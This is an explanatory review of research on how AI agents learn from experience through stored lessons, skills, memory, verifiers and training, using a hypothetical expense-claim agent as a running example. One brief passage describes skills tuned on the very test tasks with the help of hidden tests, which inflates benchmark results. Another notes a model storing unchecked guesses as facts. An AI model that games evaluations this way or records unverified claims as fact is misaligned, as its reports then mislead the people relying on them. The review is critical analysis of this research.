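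Another explanation is that many lessons contain nothing useful or don't fit the task. The researchers looked at web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In one, a user asked for the names and prices of a shop's Anker chargers. The agent had stored advice about searching with precise keywords and about what to do when results were incomplete. It typed "Anker chargers" into the search box but apparently never submitted the search. When it saw unrelated products, it followed the advice about incomplete results and reported that the shop had none. Without the lessons, it pressed Enter and found the chargers.

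Some of these comparisons may be unreliable. In another task, a user asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, the agent gave an incomplete answer. Without them, it gave the total for a different order. The paper counts this as a success, but another of its examples dates that order to May 2023, so the answer was probably wrong too.

The charger case also complicates the main finding, because an agent misled by a lesson isn't ignoring it. Most of the study's results are success rates, which can stay the same while lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others. The corrupted lessons are also a weak test because most of the advice in the published example is still legible, so an agent could follow it as before.

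The remaining explanation is that the model's existing knowledge is already enough. With Qwen3-32B, ExpeL answered 62% of one set of multi-step factual questions and 48% of another. With corrupted lessons, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 44% to 47% on the second. Corrupting the past attempts had just as little effect. Each set had only 100 questions, so none of these differences means much.

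Prior knowledge probably explains much of this, because a capable model could often work out the general lessons in ExpeL and ReasoningBank without being told. Expert-written skills produced a 16-point gain in SkillsBench, so agents clearly can act on written guidance when it contains something they lack. A better test of whether agents ignore lessons would be to corrupt a detail like the Leeds office's cost-centre code, since the agent can't complete a claim without it.

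### How a wrong lesson survives

Suppose the expense agent files a hotel claim one afternoon with a card slip, and the system rejects it. The next morning the agent files it again with an itemised invoice, and the system accepts it. The agent wrongly attributes the success to the time of day instead of the invoice, and stores the rule "Submit hotel claims before noon."

From then on, the agent files every hotel claim in the morning. It also attaches the invoice, as it did last time, and the claims go through. If the agent counts how often each rule has helped, as ACE does, the morning rule soon has a high count.

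None of these successes is evidence for the rule. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(accepted | rule true) ÷ P(accepted | rule false).

If a morning claim with an invoice has a 95% chance of acceptance whether or not the rule is true, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so even twenty acceptances wouldn't change the odds that the rule is true. An afternoon claim with an invoice would test the rule, but an agent following the rule is unlikely to file one. And if a morning claim fails because the invoice is missing, the agent may wrongly conclude that it filed too close to noon.

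*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the start of this process, which it calls the self-confirmation trap. An agent makes a mistake, then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies it. In the paper's example, a company doesn't let customers pay for booking changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, and the system refuses. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. An accurate record of a failure doesn't count as a trap, but a lesson that recommends or justifies the mistake does, even if no later result seems to confirm it.

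To measure how common these traps are, three people examined lessons from simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, without knowing which method had produced them. Traps made up 22% of the lessons when an agent reflected on its own single attempt, 16% with ReasoningBank, and 11% with a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts at the same task. These rates are probably higher than they would be in general, because every task had at least one failed attempt.

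Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the traps affected later behaviour. They chose new tasks for which the agent's memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed to be a trap, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions.

| Trap lesson | Agent repeated the mistake | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

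So agents act on some of their lessons, including bad ones. A lesson that recommends a specific action is probably easier to follow than general advice about searching carefully, whether the lesson is right or wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because the cases were hand-picked and the numbers are small (20 percentage points is 12 runs).

The agent still made the mistake in 30% of runs after the lesson was deleted, presumably because the misunderstanding that led to the lesson remained in the model. Correcting the lesson worked better, but it required someone who knew what was wrong with it.

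Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that uses several models. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four attempts and suggests lessons, which enter the memory only if both of the first two models approve them. This reduced the rate of traps to 5%.

The new method also improved performance on new customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agent completed 76.4% of them with no memory, 76.5% with lessons from reflecting on its own attempts one at a time, 81.1% with the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank, and 85.1% with the new method. Reflecting on single attempts added almost nothing, and comparing several attempts accounted for about half of the new method's gain.

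The extra models brought knowledge that the agent's own model may have lacked, but this was probably not the main benefit. In a test on retail tasks the system had seen before, the score was 82.2% with no memory, 86.6% with one model playing every part and 88.6% with three different models. The vote also rejects 18% of the correct lessons, and it doesn't guarantee that the lessons it accepts are right. The voting models only reread the evidence without testing the lesson, and they may all approve a wrong lesson if they share the same error.

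### How errors spread through an agent's memory

An agent can also carry mistakes into new tasks without writing any lessons. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store complete past attempts and use the most similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This fits the finding that agents depend more on records of past attempts than on lessons, and it means they copy errors as readily as successes.

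Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. They covered three kinds of work: answering questions about health records by writing code, planning the path of a car, and identifying attacks on a network. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, depending on what it added to its memory.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
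|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that were right, or close to it, by the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new in the first two tasks, and made no real difference in the third. Storing only successes helped a great deal with health records and driving. But the researchers identified the successes using known answers, which an agent at work rarely has. When a model judged the attempts instead, the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples. Xiong and colleagues note that such a model has limited knowledge of the task and can misjudge an attempt.

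One test of whether errors were spreading compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct paths instead of its own. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. If old mistakes had done only a fixed amount of harm, the gap should have stayed about the same.

An agent that also writes lessons can perpetuate its mistakes in another way. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a cycle in which a wrong rule shapes an attempt, the agent stores a record of that attempt, and it later reviews the record and derives the same wrong rule. The agent may therefore relearn a rule after it has been deleted. If the company removed "Submit hotel claims before noon" from the expense agent's notes, the agent would still have records of twenty successful morning claims and might well draw the same conclusion from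 them.

The paper's evidence for this cycle is that faulty earlier rules tend to be followed by faulty later ones. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a model that misunderstands a task could write the same bad rule twice without relying on its memory.

The paper also compares kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science experiments, using three open models. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents succeeded on 40.6% of new tasks with no memory, 53.5% with stored attempts, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. Lessons alone helped on average, but adding them to stored attempts lowered the score. The weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, completed 9.4% of the science tasks with no memory and 7.2% with both kinds. The best average, 59.9%, came from agents that kept their past attempts, wrote new guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded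 that guidance afterwards.

### When a correct lesson goes out of date

A lesson that was right when the agent wrote it can be wrong a month later. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the agent's search better, and that nothing marks the summary as expired.

The risk is greatest for the facts that an agent most needs to learn from experience. If the Leeds office's cost-centre code changes from 4471, nothing in the model's weights will indicate that the old code is wrong. A model is more likely to notice an outdated note about public knowledge, such as the name of a country's currency.

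Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, work out when outdated notes make a memory worse than having none. Let *ξ* be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, *η* the chance that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. In their simplified model, following an outdated note always produces a wrong answer, so the memory does more harm than good when

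ξη > b.

An agent that retrieves an outdated note 80% of the time and follows it half the time loses 40 percentage points, so its other notes have to contribute more than 40 points. The formula also shows that an agent that rarely follows its notes has a low *η*, which protects it from bad notes but also keeps *b* small.

The researchers tested an append-only memory, which never withdraws a note. In one test, the agent had to learn which tool worked for each kind of task, and then the right tool changed without warning. A second version used real data files, and a third was about a user's preferences. The table shows success rates after the change. TEPA is the researchers' system, which withdraws a note when recent results contradict it but keeps the note in an archive.

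| Test | No memory | Append-only memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Choosing a tool, with real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

Replacing each old note with the latest one scored no better than append-only memory on the tool tests. The tested version saved a new note only after a success, and the agent couldn't succeed while it was following the old note. The expense agent would get stuck in the same way if it updated the Leeds code only after the system accepted a claim, but kept filing claims with the old code.

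The agents in these three tests were scripted programs without language models. The scripts use whatever the memory returns, while a language model that saw both an old note and a newer one might work out which to believe. The results therefore show how outdated notes can affect an agent that trusts them, but not how often real agents trust them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89.0% when newer versions replaced older ones. Outdated notes evidently lowered its accuracy, but the researchers report no score without a memory, so even a memory with outdated notes may have been better than none. On the preference test as a whole, TEPA did about as well as no memory. Withdrawing old notes prevented the harm there, but the remaining notes added no measurable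 benefit.

### A misplaced building in Pokémon

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. In one of its experiments, Claude played *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a series of maps. Claude kept notes in files and read them in later sessions.

According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work, Claude once wrote down the wrong position for a building. It then navigated by this note, repeatedly fell into traps on the map and went round in circles.

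Claude didn't correct the note despite all those failures. A fall shows that something about the route was wrong but not what, like the bare "rejected" from the claims system. Claude could have taken a wrong turn or mistimed a step. As long as it trusted the note, such explanations would have seemed more likely than a mistake in its map, so each new attempt started from the same false position.

The correction came from dreaming, Anthropic's process for reviewing past sessions while the agent is idle. During the review, Claude compared its note with the original logs, found a mismatch and rewrote the note. It later got through that part of the game. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) traces the idea of dreaming to researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, who proposed that models use the time between interactions to reorganise the information they have.

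The review worked because the logs contained what Claude had observed before it made the mistake. If the agent had kept only its notes, there would have been nothing to check them against. This is a reason to keep the raw record of an attempt even after drawing a lesson from it, although the same records can also carry old mistakes forward. This one case doesn't show how often such reviews find a mistake or introduce a new one. In Anthropic's tests with database questions, an older Claude model stored guesses it had never checked.

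The mistake was also easy to correct. The building's true position was in the logs, so Claude only had to compare two descriptions of the same place. The expense agent's rule about filing before noon would be harder to catch. A careful reviewer might notice in the logs that the time and the attachment changed together and become suspicious, but couldn't tell from them which change mattered. To find out, the agent would have to file a hotel claim in the afternoon with the invoice attached.

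## What can supply missing knowledge or catch wrong lessons?

The expense agent's rule about filing before noon is false, and a test could remove it. But the agent also doesn't know the relocation rule, and testing its notes won't reveal that rule because nothing in them mentions it.

Some remedies supply knowledge the model lacks, from a manual, an expert or another model. Others filter the lessons a model has already proposed, rejecting or repairing the bad ones. The rubric for extracting skills was a filter, as was Claude's check of its Pokémon notes against its logs.

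A short calculation gives the limit of filtering. Suppose each draft of a lesson has an independent probability *p* of being right, and a perfect filter examines *n* drafts. The chance that at least one correct lesson gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each draft has a 5% chance of being right, 20 independent drafts give a 64% chance that at least one is right. More drafts don't help when that 5% is zero instead, and a model has almost no chance of guessing a rule that one finance department made up. Many methods both supply missing knowledge and filter out wrong lessons, so it helps to check where each method could have got a new fact.

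### Turning manuals into skills

Documentation is the most direct source of missing knowledge. *ScienceCUA* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 168 tasks in six scientific programs, including GRASS GIS for maps, Celestia for astronomy and ChimeraX for molecules. Pasting the manuals into the prompt raised the success rate of four models by only 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points, because most of a manual is irrelevant to any one task.

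ScienceCUA has a model convert each manual into skills, which describe procedures such as plotting a function, and references, which list commands and syntax rules. Every entry must trace back to a passage in the manual. Before each task, the agent reads the entries' names and descriptions and loads up to three. The method raised success by 5.8 to 7.2 points.

The agent then practises on 108 other tasks. When it fails, a model diagnoses the cause. The model revises the entry if it was wrong, or writes a missing one if the manual supports it. If the agent only had trouble operating the interface, the library stays as it is. A fresh session then repeats the task with the new or revised entry and no record of the earlier failures. The system considers the change for the library only if that session succeeds.

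| What the agent had | Grok-4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 37.5% | 51.4% |
| Library from the manuals | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| The same, revised by Trace2Skill | 46.4% | 60.5% |
| The same, after practice that could only revise entries | 51.5% | 63.1% |
| The same, after practice that could also add entries | 54.6% | 65.8% |

These averages give each program equal weight, and one program has only 16 tasks, so a single task can move the average by a point. The smaller differences in the table are therefore uncertain, but the total gains of 17.1 and 14.4 points are large.

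The manuals and practice filled each other's gaps. Some manuals described a different version of the software from the one installed, and the agent could discover this only by trying the software. The GRASS GIS manual covers so much that the first library left out details the tasks needed, and Grok-4.6 scored 14.7 points lower on that program when practice couldn't add entries to the library. Both sources helped less with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, because a general guide rarely contains the proof a task requires. Grok-4.6 solved 11.5% of those tasks with or without the first library, and 19.2% after practice.

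All these manuals are public, so the models may have been trained on them, and the library may have helped partly by prompting the models to recall information they had already learned. A company's private expense policy would better test whether the library can supply new knowledge.

The way people write documentation also matters. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the official documentation for two business systems, ERPNext and ServiceNow. Each ERPNext page explains how to create or manage one kind of record, and the pages gave the agent internal names it couldn't have found by exploring the system. ServiceNow's pages led it into needlessly complicated approaches, and it spent much of its limited tool calls on reading. A long finance handbook could do the same to the expense agent.

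Manuals can supply knowledge only if somebody wrote it down and the agent can recognise which part applies. ScienceCUA's practice stage also needs tasks with reliable results.

### Starting from an expert's experience

An expert can help before any manual exists and before the agent has succeeded at anything. In *Reflection of Episodes*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with *StarCraft II*, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and send armies against each other. GPT-3.5 played a text version, and its first prompt contained "expert experience", lessons from a game won at a high difficulty.

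A 20-minute game involves more than 700 exchanges with the model, so software picked out the moments when the game moved from one phase to the next. After each game, the model reviewed these moments, the previous advice and the result. It then wrote eight points of strategy and at least five timings to replace the old advice in the next game.

At the "Harder" level, this agent succeeded in 10 of 10 tests, while an earlier method without reflection succeeded in 5 of 10. At "Very Hard", the scores were 2 of 10 and 0 of 12. But each test gave the new agent up to five games and counted as a success if it won one. The earlier method's figures seem to count single games, which would heavily favor the new agent. An agent with a 50% chance of winning each game would win at least one of five 97% of the time without learning anything. At "Very Hard", the new agent's two wins came from at least 42 games,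 which isn't clearly better than none from 12.

Xu and colleagues also didn't test the agent without the expert's advice. In the one series they describe, the agent lost with that advice, lost again with its own first revision, and won with its second revision. The study therefore illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works. Trace2Skill's spreadsheet tests are better evidence that an expert's starting point helps.

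This approach assumes that the expert can put what they know into words and that the model can adapt it to a new situation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* notes that much expertise is tacit, including how to handle exceptions and judge context, and that skills written by hand are slow to expand and maintain. These skills often serve as a starting point for automated methods.

### Comparing attempts by different models

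When all the attempts come from one model, one mistaken belief can spoil them all. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had nine models from five families attempt the same tasks. The largest had about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models worked in 557 simulated services whose tools sometimes returned errors based on 24,510 real errors. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 rules for recovering from failures.

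The researchers used these rules to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. They took a failed attempt, restored the service to its state just before the first mistake, gave the model the matching rule and let it continue. If the model completed the task, they removed the rule from the continuation and used it as training data, so that the model would learn to recover without being reminded. A further stage used reinforcement learning in services that sometimes returned errors.

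Qwen3-8B's average score on five tool-use tests rose from 40.2 to 58.6. It scored 44.7 with Reflexion and 37.9 with ExpeL, and the best competing training method reached 53.6.

It is unclear how much of this came from having nine models. Dong and colleagues removed several parts of the training one at a time, and each removal lowered the scores, but they did not test a single model in place of the pool. Qwen3-8B generated the continuations itself, so it could already carry out many of the recoveries once it had the rule.

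A varied pool of models can pass on only what at least one member knows or discovers. If one model opens an old claim and finds the Leeds office's cost-centre code, the others can learn from its success. If none does, nine failed attempts may be little more useful than one. The method also needs a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded.

### A verifier that writes its own tests

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two separate sessions. The first session writes a skill and attempts a task with it. The second session, the verifier, is given the task, its input files and the output, but not the skill or the reasoning behind it. The verifier writes and runs tests for the output and explains any failures. The first session then revises the skill.

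Once the output passes all these tests, a fresh session uses the skill, and the benchmark's hidden tests return only a pass or fail. After a fail, the verifier writes harder tests and the cycle repeats, for at most five rounds of hidden tests. The name refers to how the skill and the tests develop together.

The researchers used 85 SkillsBench tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
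|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| A skill it wrote in one pass | 32.0% |
| Background documents only | 42.4% |
| Skills refined with documents and hidden tests, but no verifier | 41.1% |
| Human-written skills | 53.5% |
| Skills from the full CoEvoSkills process | 71.1% |

CoEvoSkills concludes that agents can create better skills than people, but its comparison favors the agents. It refined each skill on the same task used for the final test, and used the hidden tests to decide when to stop. The people had to write skills for a whole class of tasks. On 75 of the 85 tasks, the refined skill had already passed every hidden test, so the 71.1% score largely measures how reliably a fresh agent can repeat a solution. The same skills raised six other models' scores by 35 to 44 points, but stored solutions would do the same.

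*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a more modest result from another system that creates its own skills. On SkillLearnBench, agents performed better with these skills than without any, but worse than with human-written ones.

The version without the verifier scored 30 points lower than the full version, even though it also had the documents and the hidden tests. This result is more informative than the comparison with people. Part of the gap may come from extra attempts, since the full version could make up to 15 repairs between hidden tests, and each reduced version had only one run. The documents alone raised the score by 11.8 points, by supplying information that no filter could.

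The verifier fell short on a task in which the agent had to work out a planet's orbital period from changes in a star's brightness. The agent's answer passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but only three of the four hidden ones, because the verifier accepted an error of 1% and the hidden test required five correct decimal places. Later, the verifier calculated the period itself, got 3.24158 days and rejected the agent's answer of 3.24156, which was more accurate. The agent reached a full score only after it had failed the hidden tests twice and switched to a better method.

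As with Reflexion's self-written tests, using one model as both writer and verifier makes such gaps harder to close. If the writer and verifier each misread 20% of tasks independently, both will misread only 4% of tasks. If they share the same misunderstandings, both will misread the same 20%. Running the verifier in a separate session keeps the writer's reasoning from swaying it, but the two still have the same weights, so an expense agent and its verifier could both mistake a card slip for a receipt.

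### Rebuilding an attempt from the skill

A skill can also fail by leaving out a step that made the original attempt work. *MIND-Skill* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) tests for this by having one agent write a skill from a successful trajectory and a second agent do the same task with the skill but without seeing the trajectory.

The system then makes three checks. A judge model compares the two attempts and notes differences in strategy, ignoring details such as which commands each agent used. The environment shows whether the second attempt succeeded. A rubric penalises skills that are unclear or that copy details specific to the original task. A model uses the results to revise the instructions for writing the skill, and the process repeats up to eight times.

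On new tasks from AppWorld and a test of multi-step function calls, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 42.8 without skills, 51.0 with skills written in a single pass and 59.1 with skills from the full process. ACE averaged 56.1 and Trace2Skill 55.1. Comparing the two attempts seems important. On AppWorld's harder tasks, the success rate was 51.8% with all three checks but 45.8% without that comparison, only slightly above the 45.1% for single-pass skills.

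MIND-Skill learned from a frontier model's successful trajectories, with reference solutions as a fallback. Much of the knowledge in its skills may therefore have come from outside Qwen3.5-122B. The checks helped preserve that knowledge. The process can't begin without a successful attempt or a solution to copy.

The second agent also uses its own knowledge. If a skill omits a step that this agent would take anyway, the attempt will succeed and the omission will go unnoticed, though a weaker agent might need the step.

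Saving a trajectory also doesn't show which parts of it mattered. A skill with the instruction to file hotel claims with an invoice before noon would pass the first two checks, and only the rubric might remove the noon deadline as unnecessary.

### Training on reflections

Training on reflections puts their lessons into the weights, so the model can act on them without finding and reading a note.

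*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of experts at work. At each step, the model tries a few actions the expert didn't take and observes the results. It then explains why the expert's choice was better. In the simulated shop, for example, the expert picks a $15 blue shirt and the model tries a $30 red one. The model explains that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget, then trains on this explanation together with the expert's action.

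In a second method, the model first trains to predict what the environment will return after each action, then trains to imitate the expert. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Imitating the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation, with explanations written without trying other actions | 25.0% | 74.2% |
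| Imitation, with explanations based on observed outcomes | 58.2% | 85.2% |
| Predicting outcomes, then imitation | 58.6% | 85.9% |

Explanations that the model wrote from its own knowledge made it perform worse than plain imitation did, probably because some of them were false. Explanations that drew on what had happened made it perform better. These results fit the weak form of the prior-knowledge assumption.

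The method still depends on expert recordings to identify the better action at each step, but it can need fewer of them than imitation does. On WebShop, it got better results with an eighth of the recordings than imitation did with all of them. The method also needs an environment where the model can safely try alternatives from the same point. A company wouldn't want its agent to submit several wrong versions of every real expense claim, for example.

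Light and colleagues used no expert recordings. They trained a small model on explanations of its own software attempts, and it gained five points. The gain was the same when they withheld the final verdict on each attempt. The model could still see the results of tests it had run itself, so it had some evidence about the code.

The researchers also chose individual tasks that the untrained model had failed 64 times out of 64. After training on explanations of its failures at one such task, the model succeeded in 1.75% of attempts at it, and in 3.29% of attempts at another. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it looks, because a model that already had a 1.75% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. With a 3.29% chance, it would do so about one time in eight.

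### Does training add knowledge or make it easier to use?

Training can add knowledge. A model that learns to predict how a booking site responds to an invalid date may store a fact about that site that was new to it. But the fact comes from the environment, and training only stores it in the weights.

Training can also help a model use a lesson it could already write down. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Self-Direction. After a failure, the model writes a reflection, turns it into at most 24 short examples and trains a small adapter on them. The original weights stay fixed, and the model loads the adapter for similar tasks.

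Qwen3.6-27B was tested on 165 GAIA questions, which require web research and other tools. It answered 38.8% correctly at first and 55.8% with Self-Direction, 10.3 points more than with its reflections in the prompt. No stronger model taught it, so most of that 10.3-point difference probably comes from making the lessons easier to use. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the adapters learned from extra examples and the system also allows a last attempt without the adapter.

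The GAIA gain partly comes from extra attempts. The system retried only the questions that the known answers showed it had got wrong, and three attempts at each question without any lessons raised the score by 10.9 points. Extra attempts don't explain the gain on new tasks, where three adapters trained on one kind of office task raised success on another kind from 75.0% to 87.5%.

An adapter for the wrong task made the model perform worse than it did with no adapter, so negative transfer can also occur in the weights. Light and colleagues warn that training could reinforce plausible but mistaken explanations. A company that keeps its adapters separate could at least delete a faulty one.

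### What do these methods cost?

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals made into skills (ScienceCUA) | Documentation and practice tasks with reliable results | Extracting entries, then testing each change | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Expert experience (Reflection of Episodes) | An expert who can explain what worked | The expert's time | Tacit knowledge and unforeseen situations |
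| A pool of models (Agent-Reflex) | A reliable check and at least one success | Nine models' attempts at every task, plus training | Facts that no model knows or finds |
| An evolving verifier (CoEvoSkills) | Background documents and hidden tests | About four rounds of checking per task | Errors that the writer and verifier share |
| Rebuilding an attempt (MIND-Skill) | A successful attempt | Up to eight new attempts per skill | Needless steps in the original attempt |
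| Expert actions compared with the model's own (Early Experience) | Expert recordings and a safe place to experiment | Several trial actions per step, plus training | Cases where the expert's choice was not the best |
| Training on self-written explanations | Informative feedback during attempts | About 1.3 hours on eight GPUs for most of the five-point gain | Errors in the explanations |

Extracting a manual or training a model takes a lot of effort at first, but later tasks can reuse the result, while CoEvoSkills has to repeat its process for every new task. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a commercial model may not have, whereas anyone can add a page to a prompt.

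Expert time is probably the hardest of these resources to increase, so it matters how a company uses it. Someone in finance could review fifty skills the agent drafted, correct every mistake and still not think of relocation costs, because no draft mentioned them. Asking that person which kinds of claim have special rules would take less time and could reveal the missing rule.

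## Do stronger models make the assumption safe?

Instead of paying for an expert's time, the company could wait for a better model. Many of the failures so far involved models that are now outdated, and newer ones do much better on most tests. A newer model could help an agent learn in three ways. It might have more domain knowledge from the start, and so recognise why a claim failed. It might test its guesses more carefully before relying on them. Or it might judge better what to record, so that the next session has the facts it needs. These gains don't always arrive together, and only the first comes from more domain knowledge in the weights.

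### Learning an unfamiliar database

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude on a task from Continual Learning Bench, a test of whether agents improve with experience. The model answers a series of questions by querying a database that has obscure table names and stores data such as prices in unusual ways. It has to discover these conventions, because general knowledge of databases won't reveal them.

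After answering each question, the model sees the correct answer and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over. To learn from a mistake, the model has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule for later questions.

According to 机器之心, some models got further through this process than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped at guessing and left scattered files, each listing a few untested ideas. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed once it had seen the grade, and wrote corrections when it was wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete the process. Most of its entries gave a rule, how it knew the rule was right, earlier answers, and warnings about pitfalls.

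Sonnet 4.6 struggled partly because it read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then explicitly test its guesses, the model's score nearly doubled. The instruction contained no facts about the database, so the improvement came from using and testing what the model had already written. The word "Wait" had a similar effect in Tsui's experiments.

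Newer models also started with higher scores. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026) gives the average reward, the benchmark's score, with and without notes.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

The two 5.5 models scored higher than Opus 5 without notes but about the same with them, so they gained less from experience. This may be because scores in the low 0.8s are close to the best possible on these questions, or because the newer models are better at handling an unfamiliar database at first but no better at learning from it. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

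The newest model does not always learn best. On the mid-2026 leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers six kinds of task, Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with an average reward of 0.196, and the newer Opus 4.7 ranked fourth with 0.183. Both learned from material in their context windows, and the gap between them was small.

Having the correct answers doesn't make the test unfair, just as it didn't for ACE's training tasks. But a real company database rarely comes with them, and ACE lost most of its gain on financial filings without them. A good tester can partly make up for their absence by running more queries, but queries can't settle whether "sales" should include refunds, because the database will return a figure for either reading. Anthropic's experiment is therefore good evidence that newer models make better use of reliable feedback, but it doesn't show how they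 would do without it.

The agents also relied on their notes more than usual, because nothing else carried over between sessions. In ContinualSkillBench, where agents could keep their earlier context and feedback, having them write skills brought no benefit on average.

### Deciding what to record

Anthropic also tried giving the models specific rules about what to write. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having notes, probably because a correct answer confirms how the model read the database, and the rule kept it from saving that. Huang, Xu and colleagues also found that skills drawn only from failures were the worst in their study. The two Opus models used a notes folder well when told only that it existed, whereas Sonnet 4.6 had needed detailed instructions.

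The same article compares how two models kept notes while playing *Pokémon Red*, the game in which Claude misplaced a building. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, including one for every battle, item and character it encountered. It had won one badge, the game's marker of progress. Many of the notes went out of date as the game moved on, and the model spent more and more effort tidying them. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without moving its character.

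By then, Claude Fable 5 had four badges and only ten files. It saved plans and rules it had worked out, and left out anything the screen already displayed, such as how much money it had. Lorica (2026) concludes from this, in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, that agents should store what is hard to rediscover. An agent following this advice would store the Leeds cost-centre code but not the date of each hotel claim. But Fable 5 is also a much stronger model overall, so we can't attribute all three extra badges to its notes.

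One of Fable 5's rules also looks doubtful. It threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, and missed every time. It then changed the rhythm of its button presses, caught the creature at once, and wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three or more failures. Catching a Pokémon depends heavily on chance, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the rhythm mattered, though it may have. The expense agent got its rule about filing before noon in much the same way.

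A legal task shows how a model can misjudge what to record when it doesn't know what the notes are for. Several Claude agents read the contracts in a simulated company acquisition and built a wiki, a set of linked pages of notes. Claude then used the wiki to write a legal brief. The brief depended mostly on the terms of the contracts, but the instructions for the wiki didn't mention this. The agents put the terms into one shared table, overwrote each other's entries and left some terms out. The brief covered 41 of the 57 facts it needed, or 72%.

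Claude then reviewed the graded failures, proposed new instructions and rebuilt the wiki. It worked out for itself that the contract terms mattered most. Each contract now had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word. The rebuilt wiki covered a larger share of the facts than the old one.

Reflection succeeded here, but we can conclude less about missing knowledge from this success than it might seem. Claude must have learned in training that contract terms matter in an acquisition, but it didn't know what the notes were for until the grades showed it. A lawyer could have explained their purpose in one sentence before the agents began. Part of the improvement may also have come from stopping the agents from overwriting each other, since overwriting would have lost facts even with the right priorities. The new brief had to cover the same facts that had guided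 the revision, so we don't know how much the new instructions would help with the next acquisition.

Wikis worked best when the relevant facts were spread over many documents. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required several files to answer, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki, so it was no longer selecting information.

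### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games that come with no instructions, so the player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs it, the games reward learning during play, exploring efficiently and setting goals when the objective isn't clear. The rules were invented for the test, so the games can test whether an agent can succeed when the strong form of the prior-knowledge assumption doesn't hold.

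The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. But scores this high can depend on the software around the model, and ARC Prize uses two versions of that software.

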